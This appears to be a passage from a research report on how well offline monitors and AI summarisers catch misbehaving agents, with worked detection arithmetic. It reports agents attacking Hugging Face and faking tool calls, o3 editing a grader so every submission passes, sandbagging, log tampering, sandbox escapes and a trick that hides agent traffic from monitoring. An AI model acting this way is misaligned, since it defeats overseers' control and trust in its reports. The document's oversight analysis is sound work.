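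A team needs to know the completeness of summaries among misbehaving cases. It could plant 100 known cases in ordinary work, run the summariser on everything without labelling the planted cases, and check whether each one's summary kept the decisive fact. If all 100 did, the rule of three would put completeness for cases of that kind at 97% or higher. Each kind of misbehaviour needs its own figure, since a summariser might handle theft well but always leave out sabotage. The team should also plant closely matched cases of acceptable behaviour, because otherwise a summariser that made every run sound alarming would get a perfect score.

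### Later tests and uses

An outside test of hierarchical summarisation found higher hit rates but didn't measure false alarms. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, gave agents 52 malicious tasks, such as disabling a firewall or stealing passwords, and had AI monitors judge the runs. A Claude 4 Sonnet monitor that could read the agent's reasoning caught 77% of the malicious tasks given to an agent based on the same model. Summarising the runs before judging them improved monitoring by up to 13%, or about five more tasks caught if that figure is relative and seven if it is in percentage points.

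Better detection could explain this gain, but so could a lower threshold for flagging. At a d′ of 2, a monitor could raise its hit rate from 77% to 90% just by flagging more readily, but its false-alarm rate would rise from 10% to 24%. Tian and colleagues had already written harmless versions of the tasks to study when agents refuse, and running the monitors on those would have provided the missing false-alarm rate. Most of the runs also took no more than ten steps and were malicious in themselves, so the test doesn't show how well the monitors detect harm spread over hundreds of interactions.

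Anthropic has used hierarchical summarisation to investigate real misuse. *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operation that ran more than 100 fake accounts on Twitter/X and Facebook to spread its clients' political messages. Claude decided when each account should like, share or comment on a post. In another case, fraudsters asked Claude to make messages to job seekers sound as though a native speaker had written them. Many such requests would look innocent on their own. The company credits hierarchical summarisation along with ordinary classifiers and a related tool called Clio, so the cases don't show how much the summaries contributed. They also don't show how many similar operations the summaries missed.

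In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described how it monitored its employees' use of Claude Code, its coding agent. A Claude Opus 4.5 monitor raised about 10,000 flags a week. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, discarded common types of false alarm and summarised the remaining transcripts recursively. One researcher then read the summaries and about 20 transcripts a week.

The monitor caught 91% of 187 synthetic attacks designed to be subtle, and between 98% and 100% in three smaller tests. These hit rates are only an upper limit for the whole chain, and Anthropic did not evaluate the filter that discarded flags. If the filter kept 90% of true flags, the summaries preserved the evidence in 90% of those, and the researcher recognised 80% of the remaining cases, the chain would catch 59% of the subtle attacks. The 20 full transcripts read each week are valuable mainly as a check on the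 summaries, but they are too few to reveal an uncommon error quickly. If 1% of summaries contained an error, a reader who noticed every error would wait five weeks on average to see one.

### AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation

Investigators who know that something went wrong still have to decide what to read. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from each other found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking a test of hacking skills in which many of the tasks were impossible, and the main aim of the attack was to find out how to fool the test's automated scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to reconstruct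 the incident.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. If each transcript were one million tokens long, at three quarters of a word per token, a person reading 240 words a minute would need about 68,000 hours to read them all. The investigators therefore delegated most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free.

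The analysis was structured similarly to hierarchical summarisation. METR ran 12 searches across the whole set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. For each stretch of transcript, the model listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, then wrote up its conclusions. People read selected passages, most of them chosen by an analysis agent. The write-ups came to well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to read much of the output from three of the searches.

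METR found several errors in this work, some only after a long delay. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure. Another described differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. A search for deception also missed that some agents had learned to fake tool calls, so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. METR then searched specifically for transcript tampering, and follow-up analysis found fake calls in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. Even that search missed some, including those by the agent that had started the message board. The fakes that METR saw were small tests and easy to recognise once somebody looked at them. The evidence was in the transcripts, but the broad search missed it because of what the model was set to look for, or because the model couldn't follow complicated background processes.

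METR believes a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. But it also says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI, so the alternative was to read a small fraction of the transcripts.

One of METR's checks exposed a serious gap in its evidence. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR drew random messages from the agents' message board and tried to identify their authors. Of 15 messages about the attack, it could trace only three to an agent in the set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. In this larger set, METR's analysis agents found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages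 and a probable author for another six.

This check worked because the message board was a separate record that could reveal authors whose transcripts nobody had selected. The analysis agents did the tracing, but people could look up each claimed match. METR did not discover that agents had successfully faked tool calls until it had the larger set.

### When a summariser and its checker share an error

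METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with an innocuous description. The analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked another analysis agent to review the summary, it replied that the summary might have *overstated* the concern, because the attacker had approval from the other agents and might have believed it had the owner's approval too.

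The second opinion therefore made the conclusion worse. METR saw no sign that either analyst was lying, and one case is not enough to establish how often this happens. But the case illustrates why repeated checking may help little when the checkers share a weakness.

Suppose one check misses 20% of breaches. If three checks make independent errors, all three miss a breach only 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. Now suppose that 10% of breaches are of a kind that every checker excuses, and that each check independently misses 11% of the others. One check still misses about 20% overall, but three checks together miss

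0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11³ ≈ 10.1%

More checks cannot bring this below 10%. The checkers unanimously excuse some breaches, so a team that treats agreement as a sign of reliability will be most confident about some of its worst errors.

Comparing two checkers' findings can lead a team to underestimate how many breaches both missed. Suppose there are 100 breaches and each checker finds 80. If their errors were independent, they would both miss 4, but suppose they both miss 12. Then 72 breaches are on both lists and 88 are on at least one. A standard way to estimate the total, which ecologists use for animal populations, multiplies the lengths of the lists and divides by the overlap: 80 × 80/72 ≈ 89. The team would conclude that it had missed only one breach. Planted cases avoid this mistake because the team knows how many there are and can count the ones both checkers missed.

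An overseer can repeat a summariser's error in two ways. If it reads only the summary, it inherits the summariser's omissions, which can be remedied by giving it the original. It can also make the same misjudgement itself, as in the Hugging Face case, where the reviewer made the same kind of excuse for the attacker as the first analyst had. A different model or a person might judge the transcript differently. Changing the prompts can also help, and did so somewhat for METR. A fixed check, such as a search for every use of a stolen password, doesn't depend on how sympathetic a model finds the agent's reasons.

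Using a model to investigate copies of itself creates a further risk. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to study the agents in the attack, and about 5% of those agents were also GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed no deliberate deception by the GPT-5.6 Sol analysts but was not confident that it would have detected any. A different model might share the same blind spots, because developers train models on similar text with similar methods.

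Hall and Thompson have begun to measure how reliable AI analysts are by testing several models on agent transcripts that people had already labelled. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest models caught nearly all attempts to cheat on tests and about 80% of cases in which an agent deliberately underperformed. These rates are encouraging for a single reading, but they don't show whether two readers miss the same cases. Hall and Thompson have only started to study whether a model can fairly judge another model from the same company.

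Human verdicts can also be wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so the faulty environments stayed in use longer. A team that scored its monitor against those verdicts would have counted the correct warnings as errors.

### Labels that lead back to the transcript

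Summaries are easier to check when every statement links to the passage behind it. Hierarchical summarisation does this with citations to representative interactions. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute that extends the idea to single long runs. The tool shows a timeline of what the agent was doing, and readers can follow each label to its source.

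The team first writes a description of the task and a list of activities to look for. Some of Transect's components then extract recorded facts, such as when a person sent the agent a message, without using a model. Other components ask a language model to label each of the agent's outputs. Transect can ask one model once or several times, or ask several models, and it stores the prompts and answers so that other people can examine how each label was produced.

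Pilditch and colleagues demonstrate this on one run of about 13 million tokens, in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to research and write a machine-learning paper. Opus 4.7 also acted as the judge. It labelled the research activity in each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, and all five labels matched for 82% of the outputs. In the timeline, the agent first spends a long time on permissions and tools, then runs experiments, then does a lot of writing and self-review. Only two outputs were labelled "Hypothesising".

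That last figure could mean that the agent formed few hypotheses, or that the judge missed them, because each output received only one main label and an agent might form a hypothesis while doing something else. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behaviour was absent. A search for misbehaviour would have the same problem. At step 32 of the billing run, the agent is both debugging and breaking an instruction, and a judge with a list of ordinary work activities would probably choose "Debugging", perhaps all five times. Pilditch and colleagues point out that agreement between repeated labels measures how consistent a judge is, not whether it is right.

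Source links are most useful for correcting false alarms. If a judge wrongly labels a step as a breach, a reviewer can open the passage and dismiss the label in a minute. A missed breach has no label to follow, so the reviewer would have to read steps that nothing had marked as suspicious. A team could reduce this problem by reading a random sample of unlabelled steps, or by adding a component that lists every use of a password, which would include step 32 whether or not the judge labelled it.

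Work that an agent delegates is harder to follow. In the demonstration, 89% of the tokens came from sub-agents that the main agent started to handle parts of the task. Transect's built-in labels for sub-agents describe what the main agent asked them to do, which may differ from what they did. If the billing agent had asked a sub-agent to "find realistic test data", and the sub-agent had copied the live invoices, the label would describe only the harmless request.

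The demonstration does not test whether Transect helps anyone detect misbehaviour. Pilditch and colleagues had no independent human labels to calculate hit and false-alarm rates from, and they did not compare reviewers who used the timeline with reviewers who had only the transcript. A useful test would plant breaches in several long runs, including some by sub-agents, and count how many breaches reviewers found with the timeline and with only the transcript. It would also need a judge from a different developer in some conditions, to check whether Opus 4.7 judges its own work more leniently.

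## Monitoring coverage, incomplete logs and false alarms at scale

To measure a monitor's hit and false-alarm rates, a developer needs transcripts that people have already judged. In October 2025 METR released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), which Hall and Thompson used to test AI analysts. The transcripts record leading models working on HCAST and RE-Bench, two sets of tasks that METR uses to evaluate agents. Human reviewers labelled misbehaviour in some transcripts, and METR then checked whether AI monitors could find the same cases.

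In one labelled case, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system for a programming-contest problem. It noticed that it shared a software library with the grader and edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass. It explained this plainly in its chain of thought. Every model that Hall and Thompson asked to review the transcript agreed with the human label.

Hall and Thompson's October 2026 rerun used GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano from METR's original study and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They kept the prompt close to METR's so the results would be comparable. This rerun produced the hit rates given earlier, which were nearly all reward hacking (cheating on a task's score, as o3 did) and about 80% of sandbagging at a 5% false alarm rate.

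### What it costs to catch more

Hall and Thompson conclude that these monitors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but don't look feasible where a team has to catch nearly every case. The sandbagging result, an 80% hit rate at a 5% false-alarm rate, shows why. It corresponds to a d′ of about 2.5. Suppose a monitor with that d′ reads a million transcripts, 1,000 of which contain sandbagging, and people spend ten minutes on each false alarm.

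| Hit rate | Cases missed | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Hours spent on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 5% | 50,000 | 8,300 |
| 90% | 100 | 11% | 114,000 | 19,000 |
| 95% | 50 | 20% | 200,000 | 33,000 |
| 99% | 10 | 44% | 436,000 | 73,000 |

These figures assume normal curves of equal width, and the last row depends most on that assumption. Moving from 80% to 90% adds about 640 false alarms, or 107 hours of reading, for each extra case caught. Moving from 95% to 99% adds about 5,900 false alarms per extra case. A company might accept 107 hours of reading to catch an agent sabotaging its safety research, but not to catch one that skipped a test.

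The conclusion is too pessimistic for reward hacking. If "nearly all" means 98%, d′ is about 3.7, and the monitor could catch 99% with a false-alarm rate of 8.5%. That would still produce 85,000 false alarms per million transcripts, but this is about a fifth as many as for sandbagging.

Developers can reduce the workload by having several systems check each transcript before a person does. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) outlines four automated layers that run before people respond: probes that read the model's internal activity, a model that reviews the run, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. A single check with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise 500,000 false alarms on ten million clean runs over five months, or more than 3,000 a day. If two later checks each passed on a tenth of the false alarms they received, people would receive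 about 33 a day. But if the three checks kept 95%, 90% and 90% of the real cases that reached them, together they would catch only 77% of real cases.

Estimating prevalence is easier because the team can correct for errors without knowing which transcripts they affect. If 20% of runs contain reward hacking and the monitor has an 80% hit rate, a mistake of one percentage point in the assumed false-alarm rate moves the estimate only to 19% or 21%. If one run in a thousand were bad, the same mistake would cause an error much larger than the true rate, as the prevalence correction for random samples showed. Hall and Thompson's advice therefore suits fairly common behaviour, such as cheating on hard benchmarks, much better than rare sabotage.

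### Prompted misbehaviour and optimised attacks

The sandbagging cases in MALT are mostly artificial. Someone instructed a model to sabotage its task, then edited those instructions out of its reasoning. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might plan it less openly, which would make the 80% hit rate too high. Alternatively, the editing might remove clues that a natural case would contain, which would make the rate too low. The human reviewers who labelled the transcripts may also have missed subtle cases.

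In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute measured how much the choice of attacks can change a monitor's score. The monitor was a system OpenAI had previously used in production, with GPT-5.4 reading each agent's full actions and reasoning after the run. The agent was Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model the researchers could fine-tune to produce attacks. According to *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026), the agent had 30 tasks that involved writing code to configure computer infrastructure, along with a secret harmful task such as disabling two-factor authentication.

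The monitor missed 0.2% to 0.5% of successful attacks when the researchers used standard prompting, and up to 23% when they optimised the attacks. They changed only how they prepared the attacks, so if the monitor kept the same threshold, its false-alarm rate on ordinary work could not have changed, and the extra misses came from lower sensitivity to the new attacks. Sensitivity, measured as d′, falls by about 2.1 between the 0.2% and 23% miss rates.

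This error distorts a count of misses far more than an estimate of prevalence. Suppose a team relies on the 0.2% figure and faces 1,000 optimised attacks. It expects to miss 2 but misses 230. If people correctly confirm the 770 flagged attacks, the team will estimate that there were about 772, which is 23% too low but might still lead it to the right decision. Hall and Thompson's distinction still holds here, although their test didn't include optimised attacks.

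### What developers publish

GovAI found published information about offline monitoring of internal agents from only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. It concluded that outsiders could not assess how well either system worked. Anthropic published the share of synthetic attacks its monitor flagged, but not the share that got through the later filters and reached a person.

OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI points out that this reveals little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose 100 runs contain misbehaviour, blatant in 30 and subtle in 70, and employees report ten of the blatant ones. A monitor that catches all 30 blatant cases and 14 of the subtle ones flags every run that employees reported, but it catches only 44% of the runs with misbehaviour. If employees reported more of the blatant cases,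 the monitor's record would look more impressive, but none of the 56 missed cases would come to light.

OpenAI's October 2026 outline describes broader testing, in which the company tries its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic and has people try to defeat the system. If the audits include transcripts that no monitor flagged, they could find misbehaviour that the monitoring missed and employees never reported.

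GovAI asks companies to publish separate figures for the share of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer and the share of those that reviewers escalate. This would show at which stage a system misses cases. For example, if 90% of attacks reach reviewers but they escalate only half of those, the company needs better review more than a better monitor.

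There is a similar gap in what companies publish about the reasoning that monitors read. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, examined disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026. They looked for five things:

- Access for qualified outsiders to the raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's architecture.
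- How easily people can follow the reasoning.
- How well it reflects the computation that the model performed.
- The share of harmful behaviour that evades the monitor.
- How much better monitors do with the reasoning than with actions alone.

No company reported all five, but each was reported by at least one. The companies mostly used private tests, and their methods differ, so outsiders can't easily repeat the results or compare companies.

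Davies and Bearman argue that regular disclosure would discourage companies from letting monitoring get worse. But they also point out that OpenAI disclosed a substantial fall in monitorability with GPT-6 Astra, attracted heavy scrutiny and released the model anyway. The disclosure did at least let outsiders learn of the fall without waiting for a monitoring failure to expose it.

### Coverage when a small share matters

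A developer can monitor nearly all runs and still miss much of the misbehaviour if it is concentrated in the unmonitored ones. Suppose a developer monitors 99.9% of ten million runs, leaving 10,000 unmonitored. If one in 10,000 monitored runs and one in ten unmonitored runs contain misbehaviour, each group has about 1,000 bad runs. A monitor that detects 90% of the bad runs it sees would then catch only 45% of the total.

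Unmonitored runs may well be riskier than average, because developers test dangerous abilities in special environments. The Hugging Face attack began in such a test. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. The roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages would make up 0.012% of ten million runs, so a developer could miss an incident of that size entirely and still truthfully report more than 99.9% coverage.

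OpenAI's statement about its monitor is plausible. About 700 agents joined the attack, and a monitor with only a 1% independent chance of flagging each one would have had a 99.9% chance of flagging at least one. The real chances were not independent, since one model or prompt could have led the monitor to clear many agents for the same reason, and a person would still have had to recognise the flag as important. Even so, running a weak monitor would have been much more useful than running none.

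A developer can also wrongly believe that its monitor covers everything. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. METR (2026) reported a bug that left calls by sub-agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours of its discovery. The employee also found that changing one environment variable, a setting on the computer where the agent runs, made the agent's traffic appear to come from another program. The system was then much less likely to monitor it.

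*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses the variable as an example of a flaw that outsiders could hardly find without access to a developer's own systems. The flaw would also distort the coverage figure. If a developer counts only the traffic it recognises as coming from its coding agent, misclassified runs are missing from both the number monitored and the total, so reported coverage stays at 100%.

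The sub-agent bug raises the question of whether to measure coverage by runs, calls or tokens, which can give very different results for the same system. In the 13-million-token run that the UK AI Security Institute used to demonstrate Transect, sub-agents accounted for 89% of the tokens. If a monitor read only the main agent's calls, that run could be counted as covered even though the monitor had read only 11% of its tokens. None of these three measures shows whether the monitor covered the agents with access to the most sensitive data.

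### Missing and unlinked logs

A monitor that reads every stored transcript can still miss actions that were never logged. If a logging fault drops 1% of tool calls at random, the command at step 32 of the billing run will be missing from the logs of about 1% of such breaches, which lowers the hit rate by less than a percentage point. But an agent that can choose which calls the log omits can hide every breach. Teams therefore need to know why entries are missing as well as how many.

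凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI found agents based on GPT-6 Astra trying to tamper with their own run logs and weaken the monitoring of internal work. The agents' reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and METR found no evidence that any had successfully tampered with it. The record of actions can be more vulnerable, as the faked tool calls in the Hugging Face transcripts showed.

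An independent record could expose a fake transcript, but investigators may not have one. Charnock and colleagues note that the Hugging Face investigators had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data at OpenAI and couldn't question the model involved. This limited how well they could check whether the transcripts matched what the computers had done.

A monitor can also miss a breach in complete logs if nobody has linked them. If the billing agent leaves the copying to a sub-agent, the main transcript contains the rule against using the live database and the sub-agent's transcript contains the command that broke it, so neither shows the breach by itself. If the system doesn't record which agent started which, the monitor must guess how to pair thousands of transcripts.

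This problem differs from monitors overlooking evidence in large transcripts. A better monitor might find the command in a long log, but it can't reliably connect two logs if many main agents made identical requests at about the same time and no identifier links each request to its sub-agent.

### Detection delays

Offline monitoring reviews actions after agents have carried them out, so a correct flag may come too late to prevent harm. In the billing run, a flag one minute after step 32 might let someone secure the copied invoices. A flag the next day would also count as a hit, but it would reveal the breach only after the agent had deleted its copy at step 58 and anyone with access to that copy could have taken it.

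GovAI recommends that companies publish the time between an attack and its detection. Charnock and colleagues describe three incidents in which Anthropic's models, during cybersecurity tests, reached the internet through misconfigured environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems. Anthropic's systems initially failed to detect the incidents. Discovering them later was still useful, but a hit rate that counted them without reporting the delays would make the monitoring look better than it was.

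An average detection delay can mislead in the opposite way to a hit rate, because it leaves out incidents nobody has found yet. Suppose monitors find six of ten incidents after one day each, and the other four come to light after 60 days. Until then, the company can truthfully report an average delay of one day. Once it learns of the other four, the average rises to nearly 25 days. A worse monitor could even produce a shorter average, because it would detect only the incidents that were easy to recognise at once. Measuring delay on synthetic attacks avoids this problem, because the company knows when each attack happened and can include the ones it never detected.

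False alarms delay reviews as well as adding to the workload. If reviewers can handle 200 flags a day and receive 220, the backlog grows by 20 a day. After 90 days it contains 1,800 flags, and a new flag waits nine days if reviewers take them in order. The monitor's hit rate hasn't changed, and the team may eventually read every flag if the company hires more reviewers, but the agent will have had nine extra days to act. Raising the threshold enough to remove 20 flags a day would stop the backlog growing, and missing a few cases might do less harm than delaying all the others.

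### Falling visibility

The evidence that monitors depend on may also be getting weaker. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warned in *Loss of Oversight*, based on 25 expert interviews, that AI systems could become harder to oversee. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening, some faster than the UK AI Security Institute had expected. Their measurements came from the institute's tests of models before release.

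One measure is the difficulty of the maths problems a model can solve without writing its working. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems any previously tested model could solve would take the same student about 6 minutes. The estimates in OpenAI's system card are somewhat lower but show a similar jump.

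The institute also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test measured how well models can omit content when told to, and the institute didn't estimate how often they do so without instructions. The result therefore can't be used to calculate how much to lower an estimate of a monitor's hit rate.

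In another experiment, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can reach. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the sandbox with the weakest protection, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts. A newer model, code-named DERWENT, did so in 32% of its attempts, and earlier models did so in less than 15%.

These percentages combine the ability to escape with the ability to avoid detection. Suppose an older model escapes in 30% of attempts, a newer one escapes in 90%, and the monitor misses half of each model's escapes. Undetected escapes rise from 15% to 45% of attempts, although the monitor's miss rate stays the same. The rise is still dangerous for anyone who relies on the sandbox and the monitor together. But a team deciding which one to strengthen needs to know the escape rate and the miss rate separately,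 along with the monitor's false-alarm rate.

The 45% also excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so neither number is an estimate of how often the released model would escape. Monitors caught almost every attempt that required the most complex actions, which suggests that a sandbox can help a monitor by forcing an agent to do more before it gets out.

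Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being watched. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, wrote that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was present. A monitor's hit rate could therefore be lower in a deployment where agents know about it than in a test where they don't.

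The companies' assessments broadly agree with the trend but differ on its severity. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, but described its reasoning as legible and informative, with no spontaneous attempts to obscure it. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

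### Claims a developer should be able to support

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific safety claims. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, set out six claims about monitoring. They include these three:

- Coverage: monitors run in every setting where the company uses its models internally.
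- Capability: the monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment, in which a model operates within the company outside its control.
- Trust: the company can trust the monitors themselves.

Claims about a monitor's coverage, capability and trustworthiness can fail separately. The unmonitored sub-agent calls at Anthropic contradict a claim of full coverage, however capable the monitor. The optimised attacks on the former OpenAI monitor weaken a claim of capability, even if that monitor covers every run. Trustworthiness matters because companies often build monitors from their own internal models, which might share the weaknesses or aims of the agents they watch. A high hit rate on synthetic attacks doesn't show that a monitor is trustworthy, since an untrustworthy one could flag the test cases and ignore a real attack that it recognised.

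Apollo Research's proposal builds on a broader set of claims in its paper *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). One is that a model never attempted subversion during internal deployment, meaning it never tried to undermine the methods its developer uses to align and control it. A monitoring record with no detected subversion supports this claim only for the settings where a monitor ran and the kinds of subversion it can detect.

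*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, November 2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it occurs during internal use and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of this work. If Apollo finds no subversion, that explanation should help readers judge whether the result reflects the agents' behaviour or restricted access.

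Four months is much longer than METR's three-week test at Anthropic, but a later software update could introduce another bug like the one that left sub-agents unmonitored. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They also want evaluators to keep editorial control, so that companies can redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

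## Choosing what to record, compress and review

Designers of a monitoring system have to decide which records to store, what each overseer reads and what level of suspicion triggers a flag. Most ways of saving reviewers' time, cutting computing costs or protecting customers' privacy also reduce how much misbehaviour is detected.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose a share π of runs contains misbehaviour, a miss costs C_miss and a false alarm costs C_FA. The likelihood ratio of a record is its frequency among misbehaving runs divided by its frequency among acceptable ones. By Bayes' law, the odds that a run with this record contains misbehaviour are the likelihood ratio times π/(1 − π). Flagging the run is cheaper on average if these odds exceed C_FA/C_miss. An overseer should therefore flag a run when

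likelihood ratio > L, where L = (1 − π) × C_FA / (π × C_miss)

If 1% of runs contain misbehaviour and a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, L is 0.99, so the overseer should flag any record that is at least about as common among misbehaving runs as among acceptable ones. If a miss is only ten times as harmful, L is 9.9, so the overseer should flag only records that are at least about ten times as common among misbehaving runs. A team may therefore want to flag possible theft of customer data much more readily than a skipped test. The harm from a false alarm includes the reviewer's lost time, the delay to other flags and any fatigue that affects later reviews.

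Monitors usually give a suspicion score, and the likelihood ratio for a given score depends on which record the monitor reads. A cutoff chosen for full transcripts is therefore usually wrong for summaries. If the scores of acceptable and misbehaving runs follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the best cutoff is d′/2 + ln(L)/d′ standard deviations above the average score of acceptable runs. The table applies this formula to 1,000 transcripts, 10 of which contain misbehaviour, when a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms.

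| Record | Cutoff | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts (d′ = 3) | 1.50 | 93% | 6.7% | 133 |
| Summaries (d′ = 1.5), old cutoff | 1.50 | 50% | 6.7% | 565 |
| Summaries (d′ = 1.5), new cutoff | 0.74 | 78% | 23% | 451 |

Resetting the cutoff removes about a quarter of the extra expected loss from switching to summaries. The rest comes from the summaries' lower sensitivity. Errors in the assumed prevalence also move the cutoff further when sensitivity is low. Overestimating prevalence tenfold lowers the cutoff by about 0.8 standard deviations at a d′ of 3 and by about 1.5 at a d′ of 1.5.

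No cutoff works if a monitor gives benign runs higher suspicion scores than malicious ones, as Yang and colleagues observed in transcripts longer than 30,000 tokens. The team then needs a different record or a different monitor.

The same cost ratio can help a team choose how much a monitor reads at once. Han and colleagues rank review lengths by the hit rate minus L times the false-alarm rate. Suppose 1% of plans are faulty and the monitor performs as Llama did in their retail tests. If a miss costs less than about 24 times as much as a false alarm, it is best to run no monitor. Reading two actions at a time is best when the ratio is between about 24 and 350, and reading three is best between about 350 and 430. Above that, it is best to reject every plan unread. Reading eight actions at a time is never best, because whenever it beats reading two, rejecting every plan beats both.

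### Screening summaries, then reading in full

Summaries of every run usually expose more misbehaviour than a few full transcripts, but a team can use both. Suppose reviewers screen summaries of 1,000 runs, 10 of which contain misbehaviour. At a d′ of 1.5 and a false-alarm rate of 10%, they flag 59% of the bad runs and about 105 runs in total. They then read the full transcripts of those 105 runs, with a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. If errors at the two stages are independent, the reviewers catch 0.59 × 0.75, or about 44%, of the bad runs and raise about one false alarm.

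| Design | Hours of reading | Bad runs caught, out of 10 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every transcript in full | 167 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Summaries, then flagged transcripts in full | 26 | 4.4 | 1 |
| The same, with a looser threshold for full reading | 26 | 5.3 | 4 |
| A random 155 transcripts in full | 26 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The looser threshold follows from the cost rule. A flag at the screening stage multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by 0.59/0.10 = 5.9, so reviewers should require 5.9 times less evidence from the full transcript than if they were reading every transcript. If the right false-alarm rate for reading everything was 1%, the rate for screened transcripts should be about 4%, which raises the hit rate at that stage to 90%.

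The screening limits the overall hit rate to 59%, however well reviewers read the flagged transcripts. Allowing 20% false alarms during screening would raise the overall hit rate from 44% to 56%, but reviewers would need another 17 hours to catch roughly one more case.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

An ambiguous run can look suspicious both in summary and in full, so errors at the two stages are unlikely to be independent. The table shows what happens if the two stages' suspicion scores are correlated among bad runs and among acceptable ones.

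| Correlation between scores | Overall hit rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 51% | 5 |
| 1 | 59% | 10 |

Correlation raises the hit rate here because the bad runs that the screening flags tend to be the easiest to recognise when read in full. But the full reading then removes fewer false alarms, and reviewers still never see the 41% of bad runs that the screening missed.

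If a flag from either overseer is enough, correlated errors lower the combined hit rate instead. Two overseers with hit rates of 59% and 75% would together catch 90% of bad runs if their errors were independent, but 83% at a correlation of 0.5. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), which combines a monitor of a model's internal features with a hand-written rule, concludes that accepting either flag helps when the two monitors miss different cases, and requiring both helps when they raise different false alarms.

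A second monitor may add little in practice. When Mohl and colleagues searched for tests that revealed their answers to the test-taker, GPT-5.4 caught 70% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42%. Accepting a flag from either model caught 75%, compared with the 83% expected if their errors were independent, and raised the false-alarm rate from 16% with GPT-5.4 alone to 20%. The shortfall could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the 75% figure runs from 63% to 88%.

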